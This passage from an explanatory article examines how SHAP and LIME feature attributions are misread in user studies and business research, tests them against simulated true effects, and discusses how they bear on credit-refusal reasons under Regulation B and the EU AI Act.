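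Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers several rankings of the same features, each based on a different summary of the attributions, such as their range. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, because they noticed complexities that the usual ranking had hidden. They also worried about how long it would take to compare the rankings.

Specialists can misstate the definition. Okeson and colleagues, who include Lundberg, write that the attributions for a data point sum to the expected value of its prediction, but the attributions sum to the prediction minus the expected output.

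In other studies, people rate how well they think they understand an explanation. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to SHAP charts and reports that lay readers rated these charts easier to understand, especially when the text was tailored to the context. To assess its software's usability and users' satisfaction, *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts produce and interpret a SHAP explanation. Such ratings are weak evidence of correct understanding, since Xuan and colleagues found that people misread some of the most comprehensible explanations most often. Readers could also give high ratings to a fluent paragraph that wrongly advises them to raise a feature's value.

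### Conclusions in business research

Researchers have more time than survey participants to consider what an attribution means, and they have reviewers to correct them. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. They did a keyword search of Web of Science, the journals of INFORMS (a professional society for operations research) and the preprint site SSRN, and found over 700 papers. They went through these until they had 150 that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. Of the 150, 91% used SHAP and 14% used LIME.

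In 63 of the 150 papers that Ragodos and colleagues reviewed (42%), the authors clearly drew conclusions about the data from an explanation of the model. Another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. Top journals had published 76% of the 63 papers and 73% of all 150, so the problem was about as common there as elsewhere. The reviewers counted a journal as "top" if it belonged to INFORMS or had a five-year impact factor of at least 5. They stopped once they had 150 papers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

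Some authors took a positive SHAP value to mean that a feature promotes the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance to the outcome, or picked out the top few for policymakers to act on. In one study of hotels, the authors claimed that SHAP revealed what drives guest satisfaction and that managers should plan their services accordingly. Another author recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

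To test whether SHAP and LIME could support such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues compared attributions with known marginal effects, meaning how the outcome changes with each feature in the data. A marginal effect need not be causal, so this standard is easier to meet than the one for a claim about the world.

Researchers simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and approved or rejected them using a rule that was linear apart from a cutoff and some noise. A neural network trained on these data predicted the decision correctly for 86% of new applicants. For 100 applicants, the researchers checked whether each attribution had the same sign as the feature's true effect and whether the attributions ranked the features correctly. SHAP did no better than random numbers on either test, while LIME did considerably better.

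They then repeated the comparison on 100 simulated datasets with independent features, linear rules and no noise. With more than 20 features, SHAP's signs generally matched the true effects less than half the time, and LIME's matched about half the time.

Ragodos and colleagues call this alarming, but for SHAP the test has the same flaw as Bilodeau and colleagues' test of direction. Even in a linear model, an attribution's sign depends on whether the feature's value is above or below its mean. Exact attributions for the true rule would have done about as badly, so the test is weak evidence about whether the networks had learned the right relationships. It does show that authors can't infer a feature's effect from the sign of its SHAP value.

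A simulated applicant called John illustrates two errors. John had no delinquent payments, while the average applicant had 12, and this feature got his largest positive attribution. The attribution is reasonable as a claim about contribution, even though more delinquent payments make approval less likely.

John's marriage got a negative attribution. In the simulation, being married slightly raises the chance of approval and half the applicants are married, so the true rule would give him a positive attribution for it. Presumably the network had learned the wrong pattern, and interpreting its attributions correctly would not fix that.

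Ragodos and colleagues tried to recover the marginal effects by dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. The average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true ranking rose from near 0 to about 0.6. The signs became much more accurate for credit score but less accurate for marriage and having a cosigner.

The division is exact only for linear models. For the earlier model $x^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 3, it would mean dividing −6 by zero at $x = 3$.

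Improving the model's predictions and making the features independent also brought the attributions closer to the true effects. But even a network that ranked approved applicants above rejected ones 99% of the time gave some features attributions with the wrong sign. With many features, models can reach similar predictions through different relationships, so accuracy doesn't show that a model has found the true ones. A network with 2 hidden nodes predicted almost as well as one with 100, and its attributions were closer to the true effects.

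Finally, they applied their advice to real home-loan data and compared the results with a published logistic regression's coefficients. Dividing by the distance from the mean and choosing a simpler network improved SHAP's signs for all but two of the twelve features. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true effects and the regression could be wrong. A researcher who trusts the regression could use its coefficients directly.

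They conclude that SHAP can suggest hypotheses about the data but can't confirm them. They point to a study of restaurant survival as a good example. It used SHAP to find important features and then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

### Three unsupported sentences and a checklist

Sarpong and Commey list three sentences that they say have all appeared in applied papers, though they do not name the papers. Applied to the loan score, the sentences are:

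| Sentence | Kind of claim | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income caused this applicant's high score. | Use, for this applicant | Run the model with other incomes |
| One more unit of income would change the score by the amount of income's attribution. | Change | Run the model with one more unit of income |
| Income matters more than debt for repayment. | World | Study borrowers, with an experiment or causal assumptions |

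Sarpong and Commey write that none of these three statements is justified without strong assumptions about how the data arose. That is true of the statement about repayment, but the other two are about the model, and justifying them requires no knowledge of borrowers.

Reporting a feature's attribution as the effect of one more unit of that feature is usually wrong, even for a linear model. If the model uses the feature, the two are equal only when the feature's value is exactly one unit above its mean.

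Their survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Four of the items determine what a contribution claim means or warn against going beyond it:

- the model and the exact output that the attributions divide, including whether it is a probability or log-odds
- the reference input or background data, with the number of samples
- the value function
- the known failures that could affect this study, which include reading attributions causally

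Another item asks whether the charts show signed or absolute values, which would help readers of the rankings that developers use.

The checklist doesn't cover the conclusions authors draw. Authors could report their background data and value function perfectly and still advise managers to raise every feature with a positive attribution. It would help to add an eleventh item where authors state which kind of claim they are making and what supports it besides the attributions.

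Sheh (2026) gives an example of careful wording in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to a group of US insurance regulators. His chart explains a model's output for a 25-year-old driver. He describes the bar for age as the average amount that learning the driver's age added to the output, over hypothetical inputs with different sets of the other features known. He also warns that the chart holds only for this driver and doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change.

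### Reasons for refusing credit

Explanations of loan decisions have to meet legal as well as scientific requirements. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders either to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons or to tell them that they can request those reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

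The regulation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but its official commentary describes two acceptable ones for credit scores. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed.

For an additive score, "points below the average of all applicants" is the feature's interventional attribution, $g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$, with all applicants as the background data. SHAP can therefore look like a natural extension of an accepted practice to more complex models, but this is an inference from the arithmetic, and the commentary does not endorse SHAP. In a model with interactions, however, a feature's attribution no longer depends on that feature alone.

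The wording of a reason also affects what kind of claim it makes. According to the commentary, a lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". "Income" alone can be a contribution claim, but "income too low" is a direction claim because it implies that a higher income would have helped.

A negative attribution doesn't support the longer version. Suppose the bank's model gave applicants with a low income and high debt a score of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and left the other scores unchanged. The expected score would be 0.5. For such an applicant, the attributions are

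$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.4 - 0.5) + (0.4 - 0.35)\bigr] = -0.025, \qquad \phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.35 - 0.5) + (0.4 - 0.4)\bigr] = -0.075.$$

Income has a negative attribution, so a lender might write "income too low". But if the applicant took this as advice and found a high-income job while their debt stayed the same, their score would fall to 0.3.

This can't happen if the lender has built the model so that the score never falls as income rises. A higher income might still make no difference, for example if the score only improves when debt falls as well. Before writing "income too low", the lender should also run the model with a higher income and the rest of the application unchanged, and check that the score goes up.

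### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Two articles of the AI Act bear on explanations of this kind. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right, under certain conditions, to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act counts most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

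An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Neither article mentions SHAP or specifies whether a list of attributions would be enough. Günther and colleagues argue that providers should have to state what a user can and cannot conclude from an explanation. They also argue that explanation cards could help providers comply. This is their reading of the Act, and courts could accept simpler explanations or require more.

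In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed explanations of a decision to experts on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, who disagreed about SHAP. One thought it made the model understandable, while two thought it could mislead people. Others found the charts confusing or uninformative. Participants considered the explanations partly suitable for contesting a decision, because customers would at least know where to inquire further.

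Attributions can be useful in a limited way, by helping people decide which inputs to check. If an applicant sees a large negative attribution for income, they can check whether the bank recorded their income correctly. If it didn't, the bank has to run the model again with the right figure to find out whether the decision changes.
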